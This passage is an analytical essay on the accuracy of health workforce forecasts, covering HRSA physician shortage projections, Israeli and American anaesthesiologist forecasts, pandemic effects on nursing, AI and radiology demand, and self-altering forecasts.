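The actual number also depends on which physicians are counted. The Graham Center's later report, *Primary Care in the United States* (Willis, Antono and colleagues, 2021), counts office-based physicians who care directly for patients. It gives a total of 96,616 for 2019, made up of 91,037 family physicians and 5,579 general practitioners. AAMC's *2020 Physician Specialty Data Report Executive Summary* (2021) gives 118,198 for the same year because it includes every active physician in the field.

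| Model | Forecast for 2020 | Compared with 96,616 | Compared with 118,198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | 150,989 | +56% | +28% |
| Trend | 129,081 | +34% | +9% |
| Need | 95,600 | −1% | −19% |

The narrower count is closer to the 2004 definition, which covered physicians whose main activity was direct patient care. It may be slightly too low for a fair comparison, since it covers only office-based physicians. Both growth forecasts were too high on either count. The trend of 2000 to 2004 did not last, partly because the old general practitioners were retiring. There were 14,977 of them in 2004, according to AAFP's *Family Physicians and the Primary Care Physicians Workforce in 2004*, nearly three times as many as in 2019.

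Green and colleagues did not use the need model to predict how many family physicians there would be, so its error of 1% is not a success. The 2019 count shows how many physicians the country had, but not whether patients should have two hours of a physician's time or three. The same problem applies to a 1998 study that projected a demand of 35.1 family physicians per 100,000 people by 2015. In 2004 the country had 31.2 by a narrow count and 36.2 by a count that included residents, so it was either about four per 100,000 short of that target or had already met it.

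Supply was much easier to forecast than demand. Green and colleagues report that three projections of physician supply from 1980, 1988 and 1994 came within 5% of the actual number in 2000. Their own three figures for family physicians in 2020 differ by 58%, and they advise against using even moderately distant forecasts to claim a shortage or surplus.

### How the American shortage has moved

The most influential American forecasts come from HRSA, which derives demand from the number of physicians at work in the launch year. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2026), published in November, projects a supply of 1,077,650 FTE physicians in 2039 and a demand of 1,285,690. The gap is 208,040. If demand were 5% lower, the gap would be 143,755, or 31% smaller. More generally,

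% change in gap = % change in demand × demand / (demand − supply)

HRSA's projected demand for physicians in 2039 is 6.2 times the projected shortage, so a 1% increase in demand widens the shortage by about 6%. Any percentage that HRSA adds to demand in the launch year carries through to the target year, so adding 1% at the start raises the projected 2039 shortage by almost 13,000 physicians.

HRSA's total has moved a great deal between editions:

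| Edition | Gap 5 years after launch | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 57,259 | 79,080 | 81,180 |
| To 2037 | 124,180 | 167,030 | 187,130 |
| To 2038 | | | 141,160 |
| To 2039 | 146,170 | 189,810 | 208,040 |

The figures to 2035 are from HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2022), those to 2037 from *The National Physician Shortage*, and the figure for 2038 from HRSA. Between the first and last of these editions, the gap projected 15 years ahead grew by 126,860. About 70% of that growth already appears five years ahead. So most of the revision concerns the present and the near future rather than how patients and doctors will change over the following decade.

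The assumed gap between supply and demand in the starting year is a plausible source of error. HRSA long set this gap at zero for most professions. The exceptions were primary care physicians and psychiatrists, for whom it used the number of extra doctors needed to eliminate official shortage areas. From 2025 it added starting shortfalls for many other professions, saying that evidence of shortages had grown, partly because of the pandemic.

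The timing does not fit a simple explanation, because the gap had already reached 187,130 in an edition published before this change, and the first total published afterward was lower. In the meantime, HRSA had made other revisions. In 2023 it began to account for career changes among workers under 50, which lowers projected supply, and to add demand from endemic COVID-19. In 2025 it revised how it assigns newly trained physicians to specialties.

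The definition of "all physicians" also changed. HRSA's latest total shortage includes psychiatrists, who are missing from the 2022 list and from the total on HRSA's dashboard for 2023 to 2038. HRSA expects the supply of adult psychiatrists to meet only 45% of demand in 2039, and that of child psychiatrists 65%. The United States had 52,164 active psychiatrists in 2023. If the full-time-equivalent supply stays near that number, the shortage of psychiatrists would be between 28,000 and 64,000. The total shortage rose by 66,880 between the last two editions, so including psychiatrists could explain between two-fifths and nearly all of the rise.

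Comparing almost the same year in two editions helps to separate the causes. The 2022 edition projected a supply of 982,640 physicians and a demand for 1,063,820 in 2035. The 2026 edition projects a supply of 1,041,960 and a demand for 1,231,770 in 2034. If the roughly 52,000 psychiatrists in the 2026 supply figure are left out, the two supply figures differ by less than 1%. Demand for the other physicians is higher by roughly 52,000 to 88,000, or 5% to 8%. HRSA's supply projection has therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the real revision is in demand, which nobody can observe.

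The starting shortfalls explain only part of the revision. HRSA adds about 8,200 physicians for shortfalls in individual specialties and another 7,799 FTE as a COVID-19 adjustment. Together these would grow with demand to about 18,000 by 2034, between a fifth and a third of the revision. This estimate is rough because it uses the previous edition's documentation, and because HRSA does not state how many physicians it added for the time family doctors and internists now spend on mental health care. A firm answer would require HRSA to run its new data through its old assumptions and publish both results.

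For a single specialty, the starting shortfall can determine whether a forecast shows a shortage. HRSA measures *adequacy*, which is projected supply as a percentage of projected demand, so a figure below 100% means a projected shortage.

| Specialty | Shortfall added for 2023 | Adequacy in 2035 (2022 edition) | Adequacy in 2039 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery | 28% | 84% | 66% |
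| Rheumatology | 12% | 107% | 96% |
| Neurology | 10% | 108% | 112% |
| Physical medicine and rehabilitation | 9% | 107% | 87% |
| Hospital medicine | 6% | 90% | 80% |

Adequacy in these five specialties fell by an average of 11 percentage points, and two of them went from a surplus to a shortage. In the 19 specialties for which HRSA added neither a shortfall nor a COVID-19 adjustment, it fell by an average of 1.5 points. This average excludes the residual group of "other" specialists, for whom HRSA changed its count of new entrants. The main exception is paediatrics, where adequacy fell from 98% to 75% without any starting shortfall, so other changes by HRSA can also have a large effect on its estimates.

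### Is a starting gap of zero neutral?

Modellers defend the old convention as neutral. HRSA describes its main scenario as a test of whether the future workforce can provide at least the current level of care. Present staffing is the right baseline for that question, and the forecaster need not judge whether it is adequate. A forecast that the country will have 10% too few doctors to maintain today's service would be useful to a planner.

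HRSA publishes the result as a shortage, which most readers will take to mean that patients go without care they would otherwise receive. Under that meaning, assuming zero shortage in the launch year is a strong claim. It would be neutral only if shortages and surpluses were equally likely, and a forecaster who launches from a year of exceptional strain will treat that strain as normal.

HRSA responds to the opposite criticism, that the new shortfalls are too high, by arguing that they are probably conservative. Many professions report shortages that nobody has quantified, and HRSA counts those as zero. The AAMC makes the same argument about its own starting shortfall of about 37,100 FTE physicians, which it estimated from similar sources.

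This is true of the omitted professions, but the adjustments all go in one direction. HRSA adds documented shortages for physicians but no documented surpluses, although it projects a surplus of emergency physicians, with supply at 122% of demand in 2039. Specialists who feel short of staff are also more likely to commission a study of the problem. The rheumatology estimate comes from a study by the American College of Rheumatology, and the estimate for hospital doctors comes from a report by the Society of Hospital Medicine.

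Several of these starting shortfalls come from old forecasts. HRSA's 10% shortage of neurologists in 2023 is based on a supply and demand analysis from 2013, and its 12% shortage of rheumatologists on projections for 2015 to 2030. The figures for vascular surgery and physical medicine also come from studies that used workforce models. So for these specialties HRSA has replaced an assumption about the present with the output of an earlier model, which no one has checked against demand either.

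HRSA calculates that 15,628 more physicians would eliminate every primary care shortage area, using a minimum standard of one physician per 3,500 people. The estimate is conservative because this standard is very lenient. The country as a whole has one active primary care physician per 990 people, so only places extremely short of doctors miss it. But the estimate is also generous, because 15,628 is just 4.6% of the primary care physicians the country already has. If that many moved to the shortage areas, the shortage by this definition would disappear without any additional graduates. HRSA itself notes that people often interpret a national maldistribution as a local shortage. Adding the 15,628 to national demand therefore treats uneven distribution as a need for more physicians nationally.

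The choice matters most in primary care. In its projections to 2036, HRSA put the existing shortage at 43,130 primary care physicians and the future one at 68,020, according to the AAMC Research Institute. By that estimate, nearly two-thirds of the projected shortage already existed. At about the same time, the AAMC estimated a starting shortage of 20,800, about half of HRSA's figure.

HRSA's later figures for 2038 support the same conclusion. It expects 81.9 FTE primary care physicians per 100,000 people, almost the same as the 82.1 in 2023, but it also expects supply to meet only 80% of demand. If supply had matched demand in 2023, demand per person would have to rise by a quarter in 15 years to produce that result. Ageing will account for some of the gap, and the rest has to come from a shortage that HRSA believes already existed in 2023 or from extra work it has since assigned to these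 doctors.

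## What do unforeseen events do to a forecast and to its score?

Even a modeller who knew the exact gap in the launch year would have to guess what would happen before the target year. Epidemics, labour contracts and new treatments change how many health workers a country has or needs. A forecaster who misses badly can usually point to such an event, and the explanation may well be true. To check it, an analyst has to work out how much of the error the event caused.

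### Israeli anaesthesiologists from 2005 to 2021

In 2005, Israeli researchers collected data on 711 anaesthesiologists in 30 hospital departments and forecast how many more the country would need. By 2021 the same departments had 1,227, an increase of 516, or 73%, according to *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce*.

The researchers had used two methods. In the first, which they call needs-based, they multiplied expected population growth by the 2005 ratio of 10.8 anaesthesiologists per 100,000 people. (Roberfroid and colleagues would call this a supply projection, because it treats present staffing as adequate.) The researchers also ran versions with one or two extra anaesthesiologists in each department. In the second, demand-based method, they forecast the number of operations and assumed that each anaesthesiologist would continue to give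 879 anaesthetics a year. In one version they added 5% for work outside the department.

| Method | Forecast increase, 2005–2021 | Share of the actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| Needs-based, with the population expected in 2005 | 195 to 269 | 38% to 52% |
| Needs-based, with the actual population | 261 to 281 | 51% to 54% |
| Demand-based | 267 to 281 | 52% to 54% |
| Actual | 516 | |

The forecasts that used the actual population predicted 51–54% of the increase, according to the researchers' table, so they underestimated it by 46–49%. The researchers write that the underestimate was 50–54%.

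They had decided to call a forecast accurate if it came within 20% of the actual number of anaesthesiologists in 2021, which was 1,227. The higher demand-based forecast passes. It added 281 anaesthesiologists to the initial 711, and the total of 992 is 19% too low. The lower forecast, 978, is 20.3% too low and fails, although the two differ by only 14 people. The higher forecast underestimated growth by 46%, because the number of anaesthesiologists rose by 516 rather than 281. A health ministry that had planned for an increase of 281 would have been 235 anaesthesiologists short of the number that hospitals went on to employ.

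The demand-based forecasts of 267 and 281 may have been better than they look. *The Israeli Anesthesiology Physician Workforce* (2006), the original publication, projected a need for 250 to 300 new anaesthesiologists between 2005 and 2015, and both forecasts fall in that range. If they were forecasts for 2015, the researchers compared ten years of forecast growth with sixteen years of actual growth. At the same yearly pace, the forecast increase by 2021 would have been 427 to 450, or 83% to 87% of the actual increase. The needs-based figures don't have this problem, since 195 matches sixteen years of the population growth that the researchers expected.

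### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Rerunning a forecast with the true inputs, as Rosenthal and colleagues did with the BLS projections, splits its error into two parts:

forecast − actual = (forecast − rerun) + (rerun − actual)

The first bracket is the error from wrong inputs. The second is the error the model makes even when its inputs are right. For the needs-based forecast without extra staff, the numbers are

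195 − 516 = (195 − 261) + (261 − 516)

−321 = −66 − 255

The researchers expected the population to grow by about 113,000 people a year, but it grew by about 152,000. This error accounts for 66 of the 321 missing anaesthesiologists, or 21%. The other 79% would have remained even if the researchers had known the future population exactly. In the versions with extra staff, the population accounts for less, 14% and 5%. Those versions are a weaker guide, because one extra anaesthesiologist per department adds 37 to the original forecast but only 10 to the rerun.

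The model failed because it held the ratio of anaesthesiologists to population constant, and the ratio rose from 10.8 to 13.2 per 100,000. When the researchers reran the forecast with 13.2, they still got an increase of only 319 to 336 anaesthesiologists, because they applied the new ratio only to the people added since 2005. Israel already had 6.91 million people that year, according to Wimpfheimer, Ginosar and colleagues (2024) in *The Israeli anesthesiology workforce crisis*. Adding 2.4 anaesthesiologists per 100,000 for those people gives another 166, which brings the lowest estimate to 485, close to the actual increase of 516. Nearly all the model's error therefore comes from the rise in the ratio, for which the researchers offer several reasons.

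Ageing was the easiest reason to foresee. Between 2005 and 2021 the number of Israelis aged 65 or over rose by 70%, from 675,000 to 1.145 million, while the whole population grew by 34%. The number of anaesthesiologists grew by 73%. Raising staff numbers in line with the older population would have given a forecast of about 1,206 for 2021, within 2% of the outcome. The close match is partly luck, since births also create work for anaesthesiologists and rose by only 22%. It is also easy to pick a good rule once the answer is known. But everyone aged 65 or over in 2021 was already at least 49 in 2005, so demographers could have forecast the size of this group fairly well. Leaving age out of the model may have caused a large part of the error. The researchers had assumed at the start of their comparison that unforeseen and disruptive events were the main cause.

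The 2011 contract between the government and the Israel Medical Association, the doctors' union, is a better example of a shock. It gave anaesthesiologists two more weeks of leave a year and an extra day off after working from Friday to Saturday morning. The researchers estimate that the leave reduced each anaesthesiologist's available time by 4% to 5%. In a workforce of 1,227, that equals about 50 to 60 people, or between a fifth and a quarter of the 255 that remain unexplained when the true population is used.

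Whether a miss counts as a wrong input or a wrong model depends on how the model is built, as the contract also shows. The needs-based method has no variable for working time, so the contract's effect becomes part of the model's error. In the demand-based method, the same contract would appear as a wrong productivity assumption, which an analyst could correct in a rerun. Making more assumptions explicit makes a miss easier to explain later, though not necessarily easier to avoid.

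In the third, slower change, surgeons and other specialists moved many procedures out of operating theatres, where Israel counts them, into places such as catheterisation laboratories and endoscopy suites, where it mostly doesn't. Between 2010 and 2022, coronary bypass operations in Israel fell by 8%, while angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery through a thin tube, rose by 28%. Angioplasty only sometimes requires an anaesthesiologist, but replacing a heart valve through a tube generally does. Doctors can also offer this valve replacement to patients too frail for open surgery, so it added new patients as well as moving existing ones.

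Because nobody records which of these procedures an anaesthesiologist attended, the researchers could not establish whether productivity had risen or fallen. If only theatre operations are counted, each anaesthesiologist gave 791 anaesthetics in 2021, 10% fewer than in 2005. If every procedure that the health funds paid for is counted, the figure is 1,063, or 21% more than in 2005. The number of operations is also uncertain. Wimpfheimer and colleagues (2024) estimated 929,498 for 2021, but *When policy meets reality* (Wimpfheimer, Weissman and colleagues, 2023) had put the yearly figure at about 550,000. The split into inputs and model therefore works for the needs-based forecast, whose only important input is population, but not for the demand-based one.

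The departments had 1,227 anaesthesiologists, which may be fewer than they required. In the 2021 survey, 29 of the 34 department heads said the specialty was in a workforce crisis. In an earlier survey, from August 2019, 21 of them reported a shortage, totalling 110 anaesthesiologists. If the forecasts should have predicted supply plus this shortage, the correct increase was about 626, and the needs-based forecasts that used the true population predicted only 42% to 45% of it. But the heads attributed 92 of the 110 missing posts to hospital managers who refused to authorise them, and only 18 to a lack of suitable applicants. Most of the shortage was therefore need that hospitals would not pay for, and a forecast of demand could fairly leave it out.

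### Shocks that pass and shocks that last

The Israeli contract changed working time permanently, so a forecaster who learned of it in 2011 would have been right to build it into every later forecast. During the pandemic, forecasters had to decide whether to build its effects into later forecasts without knowing how long those effects would last.

American health employment as a whole had almost returned to its pre-pandemic trend by 2024. Researchers led by Thuy Nguyen of the University of Michigan extended the 2016 to 2019 trend and compared it with the actual number of jobs. HealthDay's *Health Care Job Growth Dropped During Pandemic, Recovered by 2024* (2025) reports that health employment was 6.9% below the trend in the second quarter of 2020 and only 0.2% below by the third quarter of 2024. Employment in the rest of the economy was 11.4% below its trend at first and still 2.9% below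 in 2024. Nguyen's team suggests that health insurance protects health jobs from recessions because it keeps paying for care.

As with health spending's share of GDP, this trend, scored as a forecast, would get a very different result for 2020 than for 2024. If the gap between the trend and actual employment shrank by the same proportion each year, that proportion was a little over half. At that rate, someone forecasting fifteen years ahead could have ignored the shock.

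The same trend poorly predicted employment in parts of the sector. University of Michigan's *Health care jobs bounce back after COVID-19, but some sectors still struggling* reports that employment in doctors' offices has exceeded its earlier trend since 2023. The number of therapists and counsellors in private practice grew by 84% between 2019 and 2024, while residential and other intensive mental health services could not rebuild their staff. Skilled Nursing News' *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that nursing home employment fell 7.6% short of the predicted level, with most of the shortfall between 2020 and 2023. A forecast for the whole sector could therefore score well even if every forecast for its parts scored badly.

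Nursing offers the clearest view of what a shock does to a forecast launched in the middle of it. Auerbach, Buerhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Projecting the Future Registered Nurse Workforce After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that the number of full-time-equivalent nurses in the United States fell by 46,000 over 2020 and 2021, after years of steady growth, and then rose by 222,000 by 2023. It reached 3.37 million, which was 6% above the average for 2018 and 2019. They ran the same model with data ending in three different years:

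| Last year of data | Forecast for 2035 (FTE nurses) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.64 million |
| 2021 | 4.46 million |
| 2022 | 4.56 million |

The 2021 version assumed that the loss of nurses would persist. Two bad years then lowered the forecast for 2035 by 180,000 nurses, and one good year restored more than half of that. A planner who had relied on the 2021 version might have expanded nursing schools in response to a decline that was already reversing.

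The revision was nevertheless small compared with other uncertainties. Including the pandemic data lowered the forecast by 4%, but Auerbach and colleagues put the standard error from sampling alone at about 5%, and they name the assumptions about retirement and future entrants as larger sources of uncertainty. Spetz (2026), in *Regional Forecasts of the Registered Nurse Workforce in California*, compares their forecast of 4.56 million nurses with HRSA's forecast of 3.39 million for the same year. The difference of 1.17 million is more than six times the effect of including the pandemic years. Auerbach and colleagues had to wait only one more year to learn that the fall in 2021 was temporary, but nobody will know until the 2030s which of these two models was closer.

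A shock can also push workforce numbers up. In Ireland the ratio of nurses to population peaked in 2021, partly because of emergency recruitment, and fell back towards its mid-2010s level in 2022, according to *Nursing shortages and migration*. A forecast based on 2021 data would have started too high in Ireland and too low in the United States.

Some effects of the pandemic have lasted. *Health Care Staffing Shortages and Potential National Hospital Bed Shortage* reports that American hospitals averaged 802,000 staffed beds between 2009 and 2019, but only 674,000 in the year after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. The daily number of patients stayed at about 510,000, so occupancy rose from 63.9% to 75.3%. The paper projects that adult beds will reach 85% occupancy, a critical threshold, by about 2032 as the population ages.

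Total nurse numbers recovered, but the share of nurses working in hospitals fell from 60.3% before the pandemic to 57.8% in 2022 and 2023. If the share had not changed, hospitals would have had about 84,000 more nurses. Auerbach and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why hospitals reported shortages while the national workforce was growing quickly. Forecasters of hospital staffing may therefore face a permanent change from the pandemic, even though its effect on national supply was temporary.

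In 2021 a forecaster could not have told from the data alone whether the fall was temporary or lasting, because both look the same at their lowest point. The best response was probably to publish a forecast for each case and say what evidence would decide between them. Auerbach and colleagues did much the same in retrospect.

### Keep, drop or adjust

The pandemic also affects the scores of forecasts made long before it. An analyst who checks a forecast that spans 2020 can keep the pandemic years, drop them, or adjust for them.

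The case for counting unforeseen events in a forecast's score is that a minister has to deal with the whole error, whatever caused it. Most fifteen-year periods contain something exceptional. The years from 2007 to 2022 included a financial crisis and a pandemic, and leaving such events out would make forecasts look more reliable than they are. BLS kept the pandemic in its evaluation of the 2014–24 forecasts. However, BLS assumes stable growth and full employment in the target year, so its score includes the effects of booms and recessions that it never tried to predict.

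Keeping the pandemic years can also let one year dominate the result. Suppose a forecast has errors of 1% in nine years and 7% in the tenth. The average error is 1.6%, compared with 1% without the bad year. If the analyst squares the errors before averaging them, as many statisticians do, the bad year accounts for 84% of the total. *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*, a study of GDP forecasts, argues that evaluators must be open about how much these extreme observations influence the results.

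Dropping unusual years makes more sense when estimating normal relationships than when scoring a forecast. CMS's *Projections of National Health Expenditures and Health Insurance Enrollment* (2024) explains that its actuaries fitted their spending equations only to data up to 2019, because the pandemic's effects were not representative of the period ahead. This keeps a few very unusual years from distorting the equations, but it also means the equations cannot reflect any lasting change that began after 2019.

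Analysts can hardly exclude every long-range forecast that spans the pandemic. Every fifteen-year forecast with a target year from 2020 to 2035 includes 2020 or 2021, so excluding them all would leave no fifteen-year forecast to check until 2036. A more sensible rule is to exclude only target years that fall within the disruption. Total health employment was back on its trend by late 2024, so an analyst can fairly score a forecast of that total for 2024, even though the forecast spans the pandemic.

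Adjusting means estimating what would have happened without the shock and scoring the forecast against that. In *Forecasting interrupted time series*, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar examine this option for modellers forecasting from interrupted data, along with treating the affected period as missing, giving it less weight, and using models that adapt quickly. BLS took a related approach with its forecast for 2019 to 2029, which started from pre-pandemic data. Its *Pandemic Alternate Scenarios Projections* presents one version with a moderate impact and one with a strong impact.

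Adjusting a score for an unforeseen event requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, and that estimate is another forecast. If the analyst extends the trend from 2016 to 2019, as Nguyen's team did, forecasters who extrapolated the same trend will score very well. Forecasters also have an incentive to ask for adjustments only when an event made them look worse. An independent evaluator could avoid this by writing down in advance which events will count and publishing the raw score beside the adjusted one.

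A related problem affects forecasts launched during a shock. Dubina (2021), in *Projections overview and highlights, 2020–30*, attributes part of the economic growth that BLS projected for the decade to recovery from a low starting level in 2020. Any forecaster who expects a return to normal will easily beat a naive benchmark that holds the workforce at its 2020 level. The benchmark should instead start from the last ordinary year, so that forecasters don't appear skilled just for knowing that the pandemic would end.

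### New treatments and AI

A new treatment or a new kind of worker changes demand so gradually that no single year looks like a shock. A recent example is American nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who can do part of a physician's work. Their number grew by an average of 10% a year between 2016 and 2023, nearly doubling and outpacing earlier forecasts, according to Columbia University School of Nursing's *New Research Reveals Nurse Practitioner Workforce Growth Outpaces Projections* (2026). Underestimating their number also affects other forecasts, because more nurse practitioners can mean less demand for family doctors. HRSA acknowledges a lack of data on how far one can replace the other.

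HRSA lists two technologies among the trends that its projections may not capture. One is GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes. HRSA says they could dramatically reduce type 2 diabetes, heart disease and some cancers, and so affect the professions that treat those diseases.

HRSA's model would pick up some of this without any change to its design. Its modellers build the simulated population from surveys that record obesity and chronic disease, so projected demand should fall as the surveys record fewer cases. But they use data on past patients, few of whom took these drugs, to fit the equations that link a person's health to their use of care. The drugs could also increase demand. Patients need prescriptions and monitoring, possibly for decades, and a person who avoids a heart attack at 60 may need years of care for dementia at 85.

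A 5% change in demand, up or down, would change HRSA's projected physician shortage for 2039 by almost a third. Forecasters cannot yet rule out that the drugs will cause a change of that size, because patients have not taken them for long enough.

The other technology is AI, which, as HRSA describes it, could both reduce and add to the work of health staff. AI systems can shorten administrative tasks, answer basic medical questions at any hour and help clinicians search the medical literature, all of which could reduce the staff time each patient requires. They can also detect disease earlier and monitor chronically ill patients at home, which could bring more people into treatment.

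Radiology is the best-known test of a forecast about AI and medical jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would interpret scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. An American who started medical school that year would have finished radiology training in about 2025. By then the United States was offering a record number of training places in radiology, and many practices could not fill their vacancies. If training programmes had followed his advice, the shortage of radiologists would have been worse.

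Hinton's statement combined a forecast about what AI could do with a forecast about demand for radiologists, and the second does not follow from the first. If radiologists spend 40% of their time interpreting scans and AI halves this, each radiologist has 20% of the working day free and can handle 25% more patients. If the number of scans grows by 4% a year, the extra work will take up the time saved in less than six years. Doctors may also order more scans if they become cheaper and faster.

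Experience in other specialties suggests that new technology can increase the need for staff. The Israeli researchers point out that keyhole and robotic operations take longer than the open operations they replace, so each anaesthesiologist can attend fewer patients in a day. HRSA lists AI-driven surgical robots among the coming changes, and a forecaster who assumed they would only save staff could predict a fall in demand when it actually rises.

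There is also good reason not to extrapolate from radiology in 2025. Demand that year reflected the AI systems hospitals had already bought and rules requiring a doctor to sign each report. AI has improved a great deal since then. If regulators and insurers allowed AI to report some kinds of scan without a radiologist, the work on those scans would disappear instead of becoming faster. In the example above, removing all the interpretation would cut demand by up to 40%, and scans would have to grow 4% a year for more than twelve years to make up for the loss.

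A student who starts medical school in 2026 and chooses radiology will qualify in about 2035. Demand for radiologists that year will depend on what AI can do by then, who is legally responsible for its mistakes, and how many more scans doctors order. No base period contains a comparable change, so a modeller has to assume a value for each factor.

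## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts?

American radiology programmes did not follow Hinton's advice, so his forecast had little chance to change the number of radiologists. Other forecasts have had a chance to change the outcomes they predicted. If forecasters predict a surplus of doctors in a specialty, students may avoid it and hospitals may cut training places. Fewer specialists then qualify, and the surplus shrinks or never appears. The forecast looks wrong, although it may have been right at publication. Similarly, a predicted shortage can attract students and public money until the shortage disappears. A forecast that changes behaviour or policy like this is *self-altering*.

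A forecast takes time to affect the supply of doctors because the students who respond to it must first finish their training. A five-year forecast can therefore have little effect on the number of doctors, though it can change hiring and retirement immediately.

### One outcome, two unknowns

Suppose a specialty would have 1,000 surplus doctors in fifteen years if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster works this out exactly and publishes it. For every 100 surplus doctors in the forecast, 60 students choose another career. The specialty ends up with a surplus of 400, and an analyst who compares the two numbers concludes that the forecast was 600 too high. In general,

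outcome = B − r × F

Suppose a forecast predicts a surplus of 1,000 health workers and the actual surplus is 400. The forecast may have been exactly right, with people's responses to it removing 60% of the surplus. The outcome would be the same if the surplus would have been 400 without the forecast and everyone ignored it. An analyst who knows only the forecast and the outcome can't tell which happened, because both the surplus without the forecast and the effect of people's responses are unknown.

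To score a forecast fairly, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, points out that observational data do not contain this *counterfactual* outcome. Researchers who study computerised decision aids can sometimes get round the problem by comparing outcomes with and without a prediction in use, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) does. A hospital could give a prediction tool to some wards and not others, but nobody can withhold a national workforce forecast from half of a country's students.

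Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he had overstated the problem, because a forecaster who knows how people will respond can allow for it. In the example above, the right number to publish is 625, because the response to that forecast removes 375 of the original 1,000 and leaves 625. Their proof requires the response to be continuous, so that a slightly different forecast produces a slightly different outcome.

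Governments often respond to forecasts in steps, and then there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a ministry removes 900 doctors from the future supply whenever the forecast surplus exceeds 500, and otherwise does nothing. Any forecast above 500 produces a surplus of 100, and any forecast of 500 or less produces a surplus of 1,000, so no forecast will come true. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call this the prophet's dilemma in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), and illustrate it with a forecast of Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing.

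In 2020, Juan Perdomo and other machine learning researchers founded the field of *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions of this kind, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome. This is consistent with the prophet's dilemma because Perdomo lets the forecaster choose predictions at random and requires only that they be right on average. The method also learns from many rounds of predicting and observing, but a planner with a fifteen-year horizon gets only two rounds in thirty years.

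Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions can be undesirable. In the workforce example, the forecast of 625 comes true, but the country trains 625 doctors too many. To eliminate the surplus, the forecaster would have to publish 1,667, the least accurate of the three forecasts but the most useful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between predicting well by *learning* what will happen and by *steering* events towards the prediction. A body that both forecasts the workforce and sets the number of training places could score very well on accuracy by steering.

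### Anaesthesiologists in the United States

In the best-known case, the American Society of Anesthesiologists hired the consultancy Abt Associates in August 1993 to estimate how many anaesthesiologists the United States would need. Abt's final report appeared in September 1994. Even its most optimistic scenario implied that the country was training about 30% too many residents, and its most pessimistic one implied that the country should have trained none for sixteen years. Alan Grogono, a retired head of a university anaesthesiology department, describes the case in the ASA Newsletter (2004).

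The number of graduates of American medical schools in their first year of anaesthesiology training fell from 1,609 in 1992 to 641 in 1996 and 493 in 1997. Miller (2022), in *Can a Medical Society Really Address Workforce Economics?*, reports that the specialty filled 48.3% of its first-year residency places in 1996.

At first the forecast seemed to be coming true. Practices put off hiring because they expected plenty of cheap applicants later, which made jobs scarce, and more than a fifth of the residents who had started in 1994 left before their third year. By October 1998 the American Society of Anesthesiologists was trying to reverse the effect. Its *THE TIME FOR FUTURE DOCTORS TO ENTER ANESTHESIOLOGY IS NOW* (1998) quotes a former president who told the society's annual meeting that job opportunities were excellent, whatever students had heard. In 2001 researchers estimated a shortage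 of 1,200 to 3,800 anaesthesiologists. RAND found evidence of a shortage in a 2007 survey and a market close to balance in 2013, with wide margins of error.

The timing raises doubts about whether Abt's forecast of a surplus caused the shortage that followed. In May 1994, four months before Abt's final report, Grogono's article on that year's match, the yearly process that assigns medical graduates to residency places, already described a decline in applicants and places. Department heads worried that managed care, the insurance arrangements that limit which services patients receive, would reduce surgery. Grogono believes that recruitment would have dropped significantly even without Abt's report, which amplified the anxiety.

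Diagnostic radiology, which Abt's report did not cover, gives a rough idea of how much of anaesthesiology's shortfall the report may explain. Radiology filled only 62.6% of its places in 1997, its worst year, leaving 37% empty, compared with 52% at anaesthesiology's lowest point. If the general mood caused all of radiology's shortfall and would have caused an equal one in anaesthesiology, the remaining 15 or so percentage points could be due to the Abt report and anything else particular to anaesthesiologists. The estimate is weak, because radiology may have had its own warnings of a surplus.

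Pay may also have affected students' choices. Miller finds a correlation of 0.83 across specialties in 2007 between average salary and the share of places filled by final-year American students. But the forecast may have influenced students through pay, since students who expect a surplus also expect lower salaries. If so, subtracting the effect of pay would also remove part of the forecast's effect.

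The fall in recruitment was large enough to cause the shortage. Compared with 1992, the three classes that started from 1996 to 1998 had about 3,200 fewer American graduates in total, and those classes would have finished by 2001. But foreign graduates filled some of the gap, and 1992 fell in the specialty's most successful recruiting period, so a comparison with a more typical year would show a smaller fall.

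There is stronger evidence that Abt's forecast was wrong regardless of its influence. Over the ten years to 2004, the country trained an average of 1,360 anaesthesiologists a year, more than in any of Abt's scenarios. If Abt had been right about requirements, that output should have left a surplus even after the collapse in recruitment. Instead there was a shortage, so Abt probably underestimated requirements. Students' response then made the shortage worse.

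The evidence for the shortage is a weakness in this argument. The 2001 estimate assumed that supply and demand were balanced in 1994, when Abt reported heavy overtraining. If there was a surplus of a few per cent in 1994, much of the 2001 shortage disappears. RAND's 2007 survey does not depend on that assumption, but fewer than 22% of the anaesthesiologists who received it replied.

The scare that shrank residency classes in the 1990s still affects retirement forecasts. In 2022 the United States had 36% more anaesthesiologists aged 60 to 64 than aged 50 to 54, which Miller attributes to the baby boom and the fall in resident numbers.

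### Emergency physicians in the United States

The second case has a target year of 2030, so the outcome is still open. *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce* (Marco, Courtney and colleagues, 2021) started from 47,260 emergency physicians in 2018 and projected a supply of 59,050 and a demand of 51,205 for 2030, a surplus of 7,845. Its other scenarios ranged from a shortage of 2,855 to a surplus of 14,937. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), the specialty's professional body, had convened the task force behind the study.

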